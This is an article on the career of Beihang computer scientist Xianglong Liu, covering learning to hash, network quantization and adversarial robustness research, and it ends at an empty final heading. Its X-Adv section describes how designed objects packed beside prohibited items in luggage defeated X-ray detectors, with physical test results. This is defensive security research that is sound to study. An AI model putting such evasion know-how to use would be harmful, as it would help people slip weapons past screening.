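# Xianglong Liu (刘祥龙): career and research in trustworthy AI at Beihang University

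## Who is Xianglong Liu, and what posts and honours has he held?

Xianglong Liu (刘祥龙) is a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing, where he also earned both of his degrees. His field is computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images and video. He first worked on learning to hash, which trains a function to give similar images similar short binary codes so that a computer can search millions of images quickly. He then moved into network quantization, which uses fewer bits to store and compute a neural network's numbers. Since 2019 he has also co-written many papers on adversarial robustness, or how well a model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to mislead it. His most frequent partners in that work are Aishan Liu and Dacheng Tao, and it has since grown to include safety tests for AI systems.

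Several other researchers share his name. The computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes them by number and lists the Beihang professor as *Xianglong Liu 0001*. Numbers 0002 to 0007 belong to people at other institutions. Two of them work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one at its Institute of Software and one at its Institute of Automation, close enough to his subjects that a search by name alone can easily mix them up. By late October 2025, his dblp page listed 84 journal articles, 144 conference papers and 137 preprints. Many works are listed both as preprints and in published form, so the number of distinct papers is well below the total.

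### Classifiers and training

Much of this research concerns one kind of program, the neural network classifier. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does so in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and hands the outcome to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each class, z₁ to z_K, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

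p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a network classifies X-ray images of luggage as knife, bottle or umbrella, and gives one image the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for those classes. The formula converts the scores to probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the network classifies the image as "knife".

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They come from training. Researchers collect examples whose right answers they know, run them through the network and measure the error with a loss function, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. In the luggage example the loss is 0.42 if the image does show a knife and 1.42 if it shows a bottle. The training program then works out the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves every weight a small step the opposite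 way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The program repeats this step over many batches of examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and researchers test the network on images it wasn't trained on.

Quantization rounds the weights θ to fewer bits, with the goal of keeping the model's answers the same. An adversarial attack usually changes the image rather than θ, to make a wrong class score highest.

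### Education

Liu received his bachelor's degree in computer science from Beihang in 2008 and his doctorate in 2014. The dates come from the author biographies in Liu, Huang, Deng and colleagues' *Query-Adaptive Hash Code Ranking for Large-Scale Multi-View Visual Search* (2019), which had already appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2016.

His supervisor was Wei Li, with whom he published a 2010 paper on a method for packing cubes under a time schedule. He wrote most of his other papers as a doctoral student with Bo Lang, a Beihang professor who works on data management, information security and distributed computing.

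From 2011 to 2012 Liu was a joint PhD student at Columbia University in New York, where he worked in the Digital Video and Multimedia Laboratory (DVMM Lab) under its director, Shih-Fu Chang. Chang had worked in electrical engineering at Columbia since the 1990s (*CV*, 2018). Joint PhD students spend part of their degree in a laboratory abroad, and their home university awards the doctorate. This was a common route at Beihang, and Lei Huang, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, went to the University of Michigan on the same terms. Liu and Chang published on image search in 2012, while Liu was still a student, and were still publishing together in 2017.

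### Academic posts

The biography attached to the 2016 paper lists Liu as an associate professor in Beihang's School of Computer Science and Engineering, with "over 30 research papers at top venues". It probably describes his position in that year, because the paper's reference list includes articles from March 2016. He had therefore reached the rank within about two years of his doctorate, but the biography does not give the year of his appointment or any post he may have held in between. He has since become a full professor, though the date of that promotion is also unclear.

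Beihang University's faculty page lists him as a professor, vice dean (副院长) and deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Complex and Critical Software Environment (复杂关键软件环境全国重点实验室). The Chinese title 副院长 can refer to a school or an institute within a university, and the page does not specify which.

Liu's description of his research interests has changed along with his rank. In 2016 he listed machine learning, computer vision and multimedia information retrieval. More recently he has grouped his interests under fast visual computing, which includes large-scale search, and robust deep learning, which includes quantization, adversarial attack and defence, and few-shot learning (learning a new class from a handful of examples). Beihang's page still lists his research direction as the analysis of visual big data, with retrieval, few-shot learning and small-object detection as examples.

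### One laboratory or two

Liu's name also appears with an older affiliation, the State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment, which dblp still uses. State key laboratories are research centres designated by China's central government, usually inside a university or research institute. According to Beihang University's *State Key Laboratory of software development environment* (2014), the State Development Planning Commission decided to set up Liu's laboratory in 1988, formal construction began in 1992 and the laboratory passed its national acceptance review in 1995. In early 2014, the year Liu finished his doctorate, it had a permanent staff of 25, including 8 professors and 12 associate professors. Liu specialised in computer vision, but the laboratory's remit was much wider. Beihang University's *State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment* (2017) describes research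 on software theory, software technology and development environments for computers and advanced networks.

The newer laboratory is very probably the older one, reorganised and renamed. Both belong to Beihang, both have "software environment" in their names, and Liu has been attached to both. Their Chinese names are further evidence. The older laboratory is a 国家重点实验室 ("national key laboratory") and the newer one a 全国重点实验室 (closer to "nationwide key laboratory"), though both terms are translated as "State Key Laboratory". The second term was introduced in a national reorganisation of these laboratories, which was under way by 2022. NUAA's *State Key Laboratory of Mechanics and Control for Mechanical Structures* (2025), a page from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, places that university's laboratory among the first to be reorganised, in 2022.

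Beihang's laboratory seems to have taken its new name in 2022 or later. Beihang University Hangzhou Innovation Institute's introduction to itself, *北京航空航天大学杭州创新研究院及中心介绍*, mentions events of 2022 and still uses the older name. The new name appears on Liu's own page, and Beihang University also gives it as the laboratory of a colleague of his who works on computer architecture. These sources do not officially state that one laboratory succeeded the other. If it did, Liu has been in the same laboratory under two names, and his deputy directorship under the present name dates from 2022 at the earliest.

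### Honours

Liu's main personal honours come from programmes for early- and mid-career researchers. The earliest with a date is his 2015 selection, a year after his doctorate, for the Young Talents Development Program of the China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computing. Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing, also selected him for its StarTrack Program, which brings in young university teachers to work with its staff, but the year is unclear.

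In 2019 he entered the Beijing Nova Program, through which the municipal science and technology commission funds young scientists working in Beijing. He published his first paper on adversarial attacks that same year, so his selection is very unlikely to have been based on that research. His earlier work was mostly on image search, with some on training neural networks.

The Excellent Young Scientists Fund matters most of the four in Chinese academia. It is a competitive research grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the state's main funder of basic research. The foundation has long offered a series of grants for younger scientists, and this one ranks above the Young Scientists Fund, which is for people starting out, and below the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars. Winners have usually built an independent research record and are leading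 a group or on the way to leading one. Liu does not give a year for this award either.

Some of his papers have also won distinctions. A paper on searching with mobile phone photographs was a candidate for best paper at the IEEE International Conference on Multimedia and Expo in 2011, before he had finished his doctorate. In 2014 he received young researcher support at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the leading meetings in his field. The Pacific-Rim Conference on Multimedia gave its 2018 best student paper prize to a study of fast search, with Binshuai Wang as first author and Liu as corresponding author. The Chinese journal 智能安全 (*Artificial Intelligence Security*) picked ten outstanding papers from its launch, including two of Liu's. One dealt with learning from small amounts of data. The other, which set out theory and methods for testing the safety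 of an intelligent system over its whole life cycle, is the only work on AI safety to receive one of these distinctions.

### Reading the author lists

The corresponding author of a paper deals with the journal and answers questions after publication. In computer science this is often the senior researcher, who may have secured the funding, chosen the problem and supervised the work, while the first author, often a doctoral student, did most of the experiments and writing. Senior researchers also tend to be listed last or near last. These customs vary between groups, so being listed last does not show how much of a paper someone wrote.

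Liu has moved from first towards last in author lists, as is customary when researchers become more senior. He was first author of the main papers on image search that he published between 2012 and 2016. Of the fifteen journal articles from 2025 on his dblp page, he is first author of none and last author of eight. Dacheng Tao is last author of five of the others.

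## What did he work on before adversarial robustness?

Liu's earliest papers, from around 2010, covered unrelated problems, among them how to detect speech in noisy recordings. By 2012 he had settled on nearest neighbour search, and he kept publishing on it until about 2020. In this kind of search, a program receives a query, such as a photograph, and looks for the items in a database that most resemble it. The program describes each image by a vector, a list of numbers that record features such as texture and colour, and it treats the distance between two vectors as a measure of how different the images are. For a query q and a database P, the nearest neighbour is the item p* for which

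d(q, p*) ≤ d(q, p) for every p in P

Computing the distance to every item finds p* exactly, but it is slow. According to Liu's lecture slides on his 2013 work, a billion items with 10,000 numbers each take up 40 TB of storage, and one pass through them takes 15 hours. Tree structures divide the database into regions so that the program can skip most of them, but they lose this advantage when the vectors contain many numbers. Large systems therefore usually return an approximate answer, such as an item at most 1 + ε times as far away as the true nearest one.

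### Searching with short codes

A hash function of the kind Liu studied maps a vector x to a code of k bits. In the simplest version each bit records the side of a plane on which x falls:

h(x) = sign(wᵀx + b)

Here w sets the plane's direction and b sets its position. Similar images lie close together, so few planes separate them and their codes agree in most bits. The classic method, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), uses random planes and needs long codes to work well. Learning-to-hash methods fit the planes to the data, so shorter codes are enough.

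The saving is large. One million images, each described by 128 numbers of 32 bits, take up 512 MB. As 64-bit codes they take up 8 MB, which fits easily in a phone's memory. Comparing codes is also much faster than comparing vectors, because a processor can count the positions at which two codes differ, their Hamming distance, in a few instructions. Take the query 10110010 and three stored images:

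| Image | Code | Positions that differ from the query | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10110011 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 10010110 | 3 and 6 | 2 |
| C | 10100000 | 4 and 7 | 2 |

Image A comes first, and B and C tie. Such ties are a serious weakness of the method because a 64-bit code allows only 65 possible distances. Among a million images, an average of more than 15,000 share each distance.

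A program can rank the whole database in this way, or it can use the codes as addresses in a hash table. All images with the same code then share a bucket, and the program searches only the buckets whose codes are within a small distance, usually 2, of the query's code. Many systems build several tables with different hash functions, so a neighbour missed in one table may be found in another.

### Selecting bits from a pool

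By the early 2010s there were dozens of ways to learn hash functions, and a designer also had to choose the image features and the settings. In *Hash Bit Selection*, Liu, He and colleagues (2013) treated all these choices as one problem of selecting the best subset from many candidate bits, which could be generated by any method. The other co-authors were Bo Lang and Shih-Fu Chang, who hosted Liu in New York. Junfeng He had worked on hashing in Chang's group at Columbia University, and by the time the paper appeared he was also at Facebook.

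The method begins by giving each candidate bit i a quality score π_i, which is high if the bit tends to take the same value for neighbouring images. It then scores each pair of bits for independence:

a_ij = exp(−λ MI_ij)

MI_ij is the mutual information of the two bits, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. It is zero for independent bits, so their independence score a_ij is 1. If two bits always agree and each is 1 half the time, their mutual information is ln 2, and with λ = 4 their score is 1/16.

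The aim is to find the subset of l bits with the highest total of π_i π_j a_ij over all its pairs. For example, suppose two bits must be chosen from three candidates. The first two are exact duplicates with quality 1, and the third is independent of both but has quality 0.8. The duplicates together score 1 × 1 × 1/16, or about 0.06, while either of them with the third bit scores 0.8, so the method takes the weaker bit and drops a duplicate. Ranking the bits by quality alone would have kept both duplicates, even though the second adds no information.

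Checking every subset is impossible at realistic sizes, since there are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 24 bits from 500. Liu and his co-authors therefore let each bit have a fractional score z_i, with all the scores adding up to 1, and improved the scores by repeating one update:

z_i(new) = z_i (Âz)_i / (zᵀÂz), where Â_ij = π_i π_j a_ij

A bit's score rises when it fits well with the bits that already score highly, and falls otherwise. Once the scores settle, the method keeps the l bits with the highest scores. Liu and his co-authors also proved that the bits with non-zero scores form a tightly connected group, called a "normalized dominant set", in the graph whose points are bits and whose links are their independence scores. This gives the shortcut a theoretical interpretation, but the update finds only a local optimum, so a better subset may exist.

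According to the poster for *Hash Bit Selection*, Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE for tests with several image features, and GIST-1M for tests that mixed hashing methods. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small labelled images, NUS-WIDE has about 270,000 images with several labels each, and GIST-1M has a million image vectors. The baselines included selecting bits at random, by quality alone and by independence alone. Liu and colleagues reported relative accuracy gains of 10% to 50%, where a rise in precision from 20% to 30% would count as a 50% gain.

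*Reciprocal Hash Tables for Nearest Neighbor Search* (Liu, He and Lang, 2013), a companion paper from the same year, shows the size of the effect more clearly. Liu, He and Lang applied the same selection to systems with several hash tables. After filling each table, their fuller method gave more weight to the neighbours that the earlier tables had separated, so that the next table would make up for those errors. They tested it on SIFT-1M, another set of a million image vectors, with a pool of 500 LSH functions and 24 functions per table. The figures below are precision, the percentage of retrieved items that were true neighbours.

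| Tables | Random choice | Selected bits | Selected bits, with correction for earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.91 | 26.29 | 26.29 |
| 8 | 16.20 | 26.88 | 27.60 |
| 16 | 13.15 | 16.22 | 16.44 |

The paper's headline gain of 65.93% is a relative increase from 16.20 to 26.88 with eight tables, or about 11 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from selecting good bits, and the correction for earlier errors adds less than one point. The advantage over random choice is largest with eight tables and falls to about 3 points with sixteen. Sixteen tables use 384 of the 500 functions, so the later tables have to be built from those that remain.

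Liu, He and Chang returned to the subject in a journal version, *Hash Bit Selection for Nearest Neighbor Search* (2017). In between, Liu extended hashing to other kinds of search. In *Collaborative Hashing* (2014), Liu, He and colleagues learned codes for two linked kinds of item at once, such as users and the products they rate, so that a program can recommend products by Hamming distance. In *Multilinear Hyperplane Hashing* (2016), Liu, Fan and colleagues searched for the points nearest to a plane instead of to another point. This helps to find the examples whose classification is least certain, so that a person can label them.

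### Weighting bits for each query

Bit selection chooses one set of bits for the whole database, but a bit that works well for pictures of ships may be useless for pictures of cats. In *Query-Adaptive Hash Code Ranking for Large-Scale Multi-View Visual Search*, Liu and his co-authors kept every bit and weighted the bits differently for each query. Dacheng Tao, then in Sydney, was the corresponding author.

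When a query q arrives, the method looks for its likely neighbours in a small random sample of the database and sets the weight of bit k to

w_k = exp[γ Σ s(q, p) h_k(q) h_k(p)]

The sum is over those neighbours p, and s(q, p) is the similarity of p to the query. Bits are written as +1 or −1 here, so the product is positive when the query and its neighbour agree. A bit on which they all agree gets a high weight. The method then uses the independence formula from *Hash Bit Selection* to adjust the weights so that near-duplicate bits don't count twice.

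In the example above, suppose bits 3 and 6 are unreliable for this query and get a weight of 0.4, while the other bits keep a weight of 1. Image A stays at distance 1 and C at 2, but B drops from 2 to 0.8. B is no longer tied with C and now ranks ahead of A.

The second half of the method combines tables built from different descriptions of the same images, such as overall layout and local detail. It takes the top 1,000 or so candidates from each table and links those that are similar. It then adds the links from all the tables into one graph and runs a random walk that keeps returning to the query, as in Google's PageRank. It ranks images by how often the walk visits them, which favours images with links from several tables.

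Liu and his co-authors tested the weighting on MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TRECVID (about 260,000 images), and averaged the results over ten runs. With 96-bit LSH codes on MNIST, plain Hamming distance gave a mean average precision, a score for the whole ranking, of 35.53%. Query weights raised it to 40.71%, and also correcting for duplicate bits raised it to 44.77%. With iterative quantization, a stronger hashing method, the score rose from 44.14% to 49.15%.

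The gains were less consistent on TRECVID. Query weights alone slightly lowered precision in the first five results for six of the ten combinations of hashing method and image description. The improvement came from combining the tables. With LSH codes, the full method scored 38.78% against 32.24% for the best alternative, which is the 20.28% relative gain reported in the abstract. On CIFAR-10 with iterative quantization, the lead was only 0.2 points, so the method helps most when the codes are poor to begin with. It is also slower, taking 92 milliseconds to search CIFAR-10 instead of 26. The paper describes this as "slightly more time", which understates a 3.5-fold increase, although both are fast enough for a person waiting at a screen.

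### From short codes to small networks

In 2019 Liu began publishing on network quantization, which similarly reduces the number of bits used to store the neural network itself. With 2 bits, a weight can take only four values, for example −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, so a weight of 0.37 becomes 1/3. With 1 bit, only the weight's sign is kept.

Training a network that rounds its weights is harder than rounding them after training, because the rounding function is flat between its steps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the usual training update doesn't change the weights. *Differentiable Soft Quantization* (2019), with Ruihao Gong as first author and Liu as corresponding author, replaces the steps with a smooth curve that has a usable gradient.

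The curve tanh(kw) shows how this works for one bit, approaching sign(w) as k grows. For a weight of 0.1 and k = 1, the curve gives 0.10, far from the rounded value of 1, but its slope is 0.99. At k = 10 it gives 0.76 with a slope of 4.2. At k = 50 it gives 0.9999, practically the rounded value, but the slope has fallen to 0.009 and training nearly stops again. A soft method therefore needs a curve that is steep enough to resemble the final network but still has enough slope at the weights for training to continue.

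Few groups can afford to retrain a large language model. Post-training quantization avoids retraining by converting a finished model's weights to low-bit values chosen to keep its answers close to the original's. Seven billion weights take 14 GB at 16 bits each and under 1 GB at one bit, apart from some overhead.

The standard one-bit approximation replaces a group of weights by their signs and one shared scale α. The α that minimizes the squared error is the average absolute value of the weights. For the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.8, α is 0.5 and the group becomes 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.50, a third of the group's original sum of squares. Approximating the errors in the same way reduces the total to 0.01 but uses a second bit per weight. Much of the difficulty in one-bit language models is therefore deciding which weights should get the extra bits.

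BiLLM, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, applies one-bit quantization to language models that have already been trained. Wei Huang is its first author and Liu is sixth of eight, so it is weaker evidence of his own research direction than *Differentiable Soft Quantization*. Liu is also last author of a survey of low-bit language models led by Gong, which was released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Neural Networks* in 2025.

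The 2025 papers on his dblp page follow the field as much of its effort has moved from image classifiers to language models and image generators. One studies how quantization affects Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, a year after a similar study of Meta's LLaMA3. Other papers are about compressing diffusion models, which generate images, and networks that separate a person from the background in video.

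Liu's hashing work may have led him to network compression. Both reduce numbers to a few bits, often with the same sign function, and both require optimising over choices that have no gradient. The paper on query-adaptive ranking also gives "quantization" as the reason Hamming distance loses information. The link between the two is an inference from the papers, not his own account, and co-authors such as Gong may have had as much to do with the move.

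The RobustMQ benchmark (2023) connects quantization with adversarial robustness by testing how well quantized models withstand deliberate attacks and ordinary noise. The result is hard to predict because rounding can remove a small change in a number or, if the number is near a threshold, make the change larger. A quantized model may therefore match the original on clean images but fail on different altered images than the original does. This matters to anyone who tests the full-size model and then installs the quantized one in a camera or a car.

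## When did he turn to adversarial robustness, and with whom?

Liu's first paper on adversarial attacks, *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, appeared at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in early 2019. Adversarial patches are small patterns that can make a classifier misclassify scenes that contain them. Aishan Liu was first author, Xianglong Liu corresponding author and Dacheng Tao last author, and the three wrote much of the later work together.

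Liu turned to adversarial robustness gradually as his work on image search wound down, and he took up quantization in the same period. The patch paper was the only one of his dozen or so publications in 2019 to deal with adversarial examples, though a preprint on a defence followed in September. In 2020 he co-wrote three attack papers for the European Conference on Computer Vision, two led by Aishan Liu and one by Lianli Gao of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu.

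### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Take a classifier f with weights θ, an image x and its right label y. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the change δ stays within a set limit ε. Researchers often measure δ by the largest change to any single number in the image, written ‖δ‖∞. The attacker then looks for the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most:

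max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A linear classifier shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose an image consists of three numbers, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), and the classifier answers "knife" when this score is above zero:

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.4

The score is 0.3, so the answer is "knife". An attacker who may change each number by 0.1 lowers x₁ and x₃ and raises x₂, so the image becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). Each change lowers the score, and together they bring it to −0.3, which flips the answer.

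The effect grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing all of them by 8/255 in the worst direction moves the score by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.02. This is why a model can work well on images with ordinary noise and still fail against an attacker.

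Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. It looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss when every training image has been altered in the worst permitted way:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In the three-number example, a simpler classifier could use only x₁, with the score 2x₁ − 0.95. On the unaltered image, its score is 0.25 and its loss is 0.58, both slightly worse than the original classifier's 0.3 and 0.55. But the attacker can only reduce its score to 0.05, so its answer stays "knife" and its worst-case loss is 0.67, compared with 0.85 for the original. Ordinary training would therefore favour the original classifier, while adversarial training would favour the simpler one. The example also shows the usual drawback of adversarial training, which is somewhat worse performance on unaltered images.

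Researchers can calculate the worst change to an image directly from the signs of a linear classifier's weights, but they have to approximate it for a deep network. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in small steps that raise the loss and brings it back within the limit after each step.

### Adversarial Noise Propagation

The September 2019 preprint proposed a defence that adds noise inside the network as well as at its input. In a deep network a small change to the image can grow as it passes from layer to layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, therefore trained the hidden layers to tolerate disturbance. Aishan Liu was again first author and Xianglong Liu corresponding author. Their method, ANP, works as follows:

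1. The training program runs a batch of unaltered images through the network and computes the gradient of the loss. This calculation already produces a gradient g_m for each layer m, so the noise needs little extra work.
2. The program updates the weights as usual. It also updates a stored noise r_m for each chosen layer, in the direction that would raise the loss:

   r_m(new) = (1 − α) r_m + (β/k) g_m / ‖g_m‖

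Here α sets how quickly old noise fades, β sets the size of the noise and k is the number of rounds. The program runs the same batch again and adds the stored noise to the values in each chosen layer. After k rounds, it moves to the next batch and resets the noise to zero.

Once training is over, the noise is no longer needed, so the finished network runs as fast as before.

Liu and his co-authors got the best results in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, by adding noise to only the first four layers rather than all of them. They offered a partial explanation, a mathematical bound in which early noise passes through more of the network's weights than late noise does. The bound limits how large the effect of the noise can be, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

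They tested ANP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 200 classes from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The table shows the percentage accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the network's weights and can change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The BPDA attack gets around defences that hide the gradient, and the C&W attack limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each value.

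| Training | Unaltered images | BPDA | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.1 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| ANP | 91.7 | 43.5 | 28.9 | 48.1 |

ANP lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images and did best against two of the three attacks. Against PGD, however, it was 12.5 points behind ordinary adversarial training. The written discussion mentions a slight weakness against PGD on ImageNet, a gap of 1.3 points, but not the much larger gap on CIFAR-10. The larger gap matters because an attacker can choose the method that works best. Judged by its worst result, ANP alone was clearly less robust than the method it was meant to improve on.

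ANP looks better as an addition to adversarial training. Combining the two raised accuracy under PGD attack from 41.4% to 44.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about one point. ANP also did well against ordinary damage such as blur and digital noise. With the ordinary network's error set to 100, ANP's error was 75.7 and PGD training's was 98.1.

### The trouble with weak tests

The same network's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. It was 84.4% on PGD images that Liu and colleagues made using other networks, but 28.9% when PGD could use the ANP network's own gradients. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore only an upper limit on a model's robustness, since a better attack may lower it.

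Many defences had looked strong only because their designers had tested them with weak attacks, and by 2019 this was the standard objection to new ones. Some defences hid the gradient without making the model more robust, and quantization, which rounds a network's numbers, can do the same. Designers were supposed to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built to defeat one particular defence, but this was often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though their designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

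Xianglong Liu later co-wrote a paper on this problem, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which presented a faster automatic test. The work came from UESTC, with Ye Liu as first author and Jingkuan Song as corresponding author. Xianglong Liu was the only author from Beihang. He and Song began publishing together in 2018, on hashing and on answering questions about images, before they turned to attacks.

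Adaptive Auto Attack saves effort in two ways. A PGD test normally starts from several random points, but this test uses its early successes to find starting directions that work against the model being tested. It also stops attacking images on which it is very unlikely to succeed, and concentrates on the rest. The team ran it on 47 defences for CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, and compared the results with the designers' published figures and with AutoAttack, an established set of four attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, for six of the CIFAR-10 defences.

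| Defence | Designers' figure | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularization | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.70 | 36.45 | 36.21 |
| Feature scattering | 60.60 | 36.62 | 36.31 |
| MART | 65.04 | 56.29 | 56.20 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | 53.01 |
| Large-scale adversarial training | 65.87 | 65.88 | 65.78 |

Some of the published figures were badly wrong and others were almost exactly right, but AutoAttack had already exposed nearly all of the errors. Adaptive Auto Attack lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 points on average. Its main advantage was speed, since it typically needed about a tenth as many runs of the network. It also won a 2021 competition for attacks on defended models, against 1,680 other teams.

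Tramèr and colleagues held that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs an attack designed around it. Adaptive Auto Attack adjusts to how a model responds but doesn't account for how the defence works, so it can prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. Automatic tests have nevertheless become routine. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model to guard against the poor measurement that is still common in the field.

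None of the 47 defences came from Liu's group, so ANP did not face this test, and it is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable one since. The 2019 figures give some reason to doubt ANP's robustness. Its accuracy dropped 14.6 points between the BPDA attack and PGD, whereas the PGD-trained network's dropped half a point. The BPDA attack used only five steps, and ANP's accuracy may well drop further under a stronger attack.

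### X-ray security screening

Liu's group did test its own models in another area, software that looks for prohibited items in X-ray images of luggage. This work is also the group's clearest example of a physical-world attack, in which the adversarial example is a real object rather than an edited image file. The group first built detectors, programs that locate and name objects in an image. Luggage is difficult for detectors because items overlap and X-ray images show little surface detail. Their colours indicate material instead, such as orange for plastics and clothes and blue for metals.

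*Occluded Prohibited Items Detection* (Wei, Tao et al., 2020) introduced OPIXray, a dataset of 8,885 images of five kinds of cutting tool. Yanlu Wei and Renshuai Tao shared first authorship, and Xianglong Liu was corresponding author. The bags were real scans, but software had inserted the knives and scissors, as in the images an airport used to train its inspectors. The group also built DOAM, an add-on that directs a detector's attention to edges and materials. It raised the mean average precision of SSD, a common detector, from 70.89 to 74.01. This score combines how many items a detector finds with how many of its alarms are right. The gain was largest for heavily covered items, at about 4.5 points. With FCOS, a stronger detector, the overall gain was only 0.4 points.

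In *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection*, Tao, Wei and colleagues (2021) introduced HiXray, a larger dataset of real items in real luggage. They collected 45,364 images at an international airport, where inspectors labelled 102,928 items. They use "prohibited" loosely, since more than half of the items are mobile phones and none are weapons. They also introduced LIM, an add-on that suppressed clutter around an object and sharpened its outline, which improved three detectors by 1.5 to 1.7 points.

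Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) then attacked these detectors in *X-Adv*, testing whether specially designed objects, packed near a prohibited item but not covering it, could make a detector fail. Aishan Liu and Jun Guo shared first authorship, and Xianglong Liu was again corresponding author. In computer simulations on OPIXray, the score dropped from 74.02 to 23.05 for the detector with DOAM and from 73.07 to 22.46 for the detector with LIM. Similar objects without the special design reduced the DOAM score only to 67.79, so most of the drop came from the design rather than the extra clutter.

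For the physical test, the team made the objects, packed them with everyday items and passed them through a commercial scanner of a type found in stations and airports. They then gave 80 of the resulting images to detectors that the attack had not been designed against. Scores depended heavily on where the objects lay:

| Detector | No added objects | Best position for the attack | Slightly moved | Random position |
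|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.35 | 33.16 | 50.97 | 76.17 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.35 | 24.67 | 57.38 | 75.57 |

The attack clearly works outside a simulation, but it is much weaker when luggage shifts. The paper overstates its result when it describes a successful attack on a commercial inspection system. The scanner was commercial, but the team used research detectors because the scanner's own detection software was a trade secret. The main score also calls for caution because it counts a folding knife labelled as scissors as a failure, although an inspector would still open the bag. In a simulation aimed at hiding items altogether, the detector missed 1,632 of about 1,780 items, compared with 1,274 under the main attack.

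Adversarial training on PGD images gave an SSD detector little protection. Under attack, it scored 20.19 on folding knives, below the 24.11 of an undefended detector. Training on X-Adv's own objects worked much better, raising the folding-knife score to 55.82 and the overall score from 19.20 to 53.47, but it depends on the defender knowing what kind of attack to expect. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to two suppliers of X-ray inspection services and to an airport user, and advised the airport to keep human inspectors. They also published their code, which helps defenders train better detectors but is equally available to attackers.

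### The main collaborators

**Aishan Liu** is Xianglong Liu's most important collaborator in this field. He led the 2019 patch paper, ANP and two of the 2020 attack papers, and shared the lead on X-Adv. He was in the same Beihang laboratory as Xianglong Liu when they wrote ANP and was still at the university in 2023. The author order suggests he was at first Xianglong Liu's doctoral student, but the papers do not give his position, and his present post is also unclear. In more recent work he is often listed second or later, after researchers such as Zonghao Ying and Yisong Xiao, which suggests he now supervises projects himself.

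**Dacheng Tao** had worked with Liu on hashing since at least 2016, before Liu turned to adversarial robustness. Tao was at the University of Sydney at the time of ANP and at JD Explore Academy, the research arm of a Chinese online retailer, in 2023. He is usually last author.

**Jiakai Wang** joined the attack work by 2020 and led a 2021 paper on camouflage patterns that mislead detectors. Wang was at Beihang in 2021 and at Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing by 2023, when Xianglong Liu also listed that laboratory as an affiliation. Wang was first author of the prize-winning paper on testing the safety of intelligent systems throughout their life cycle.

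**Siyuan Liang**, who was at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2023, began co-authoring papers with the group around that year, usually as a middle author. These papers include X-Adv and work on attacks against models that combine images and language.

**Simin Li** leads a more separate line of work on AI agents that learn to cooperate. According to dblp, Li was first author of a 2024 conference paper on keeping a team of agents working when some of them behave maliciously, and of several related papers in 2025. Xianglong Liu is last author of all of them.

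Liu also has contacts outside China. In 2021 he helped to organise ADVM, a workshop on adversarial learning for multimedia, with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins University and Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology. Song and Yuille also co-wrote a 2025 report with him on the ATLAS Challenge, a safety competition, but the report has 47 authors, so it is weak evidence that he worked closely with either of them.

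## How does he test whether an AI system can be trusted?

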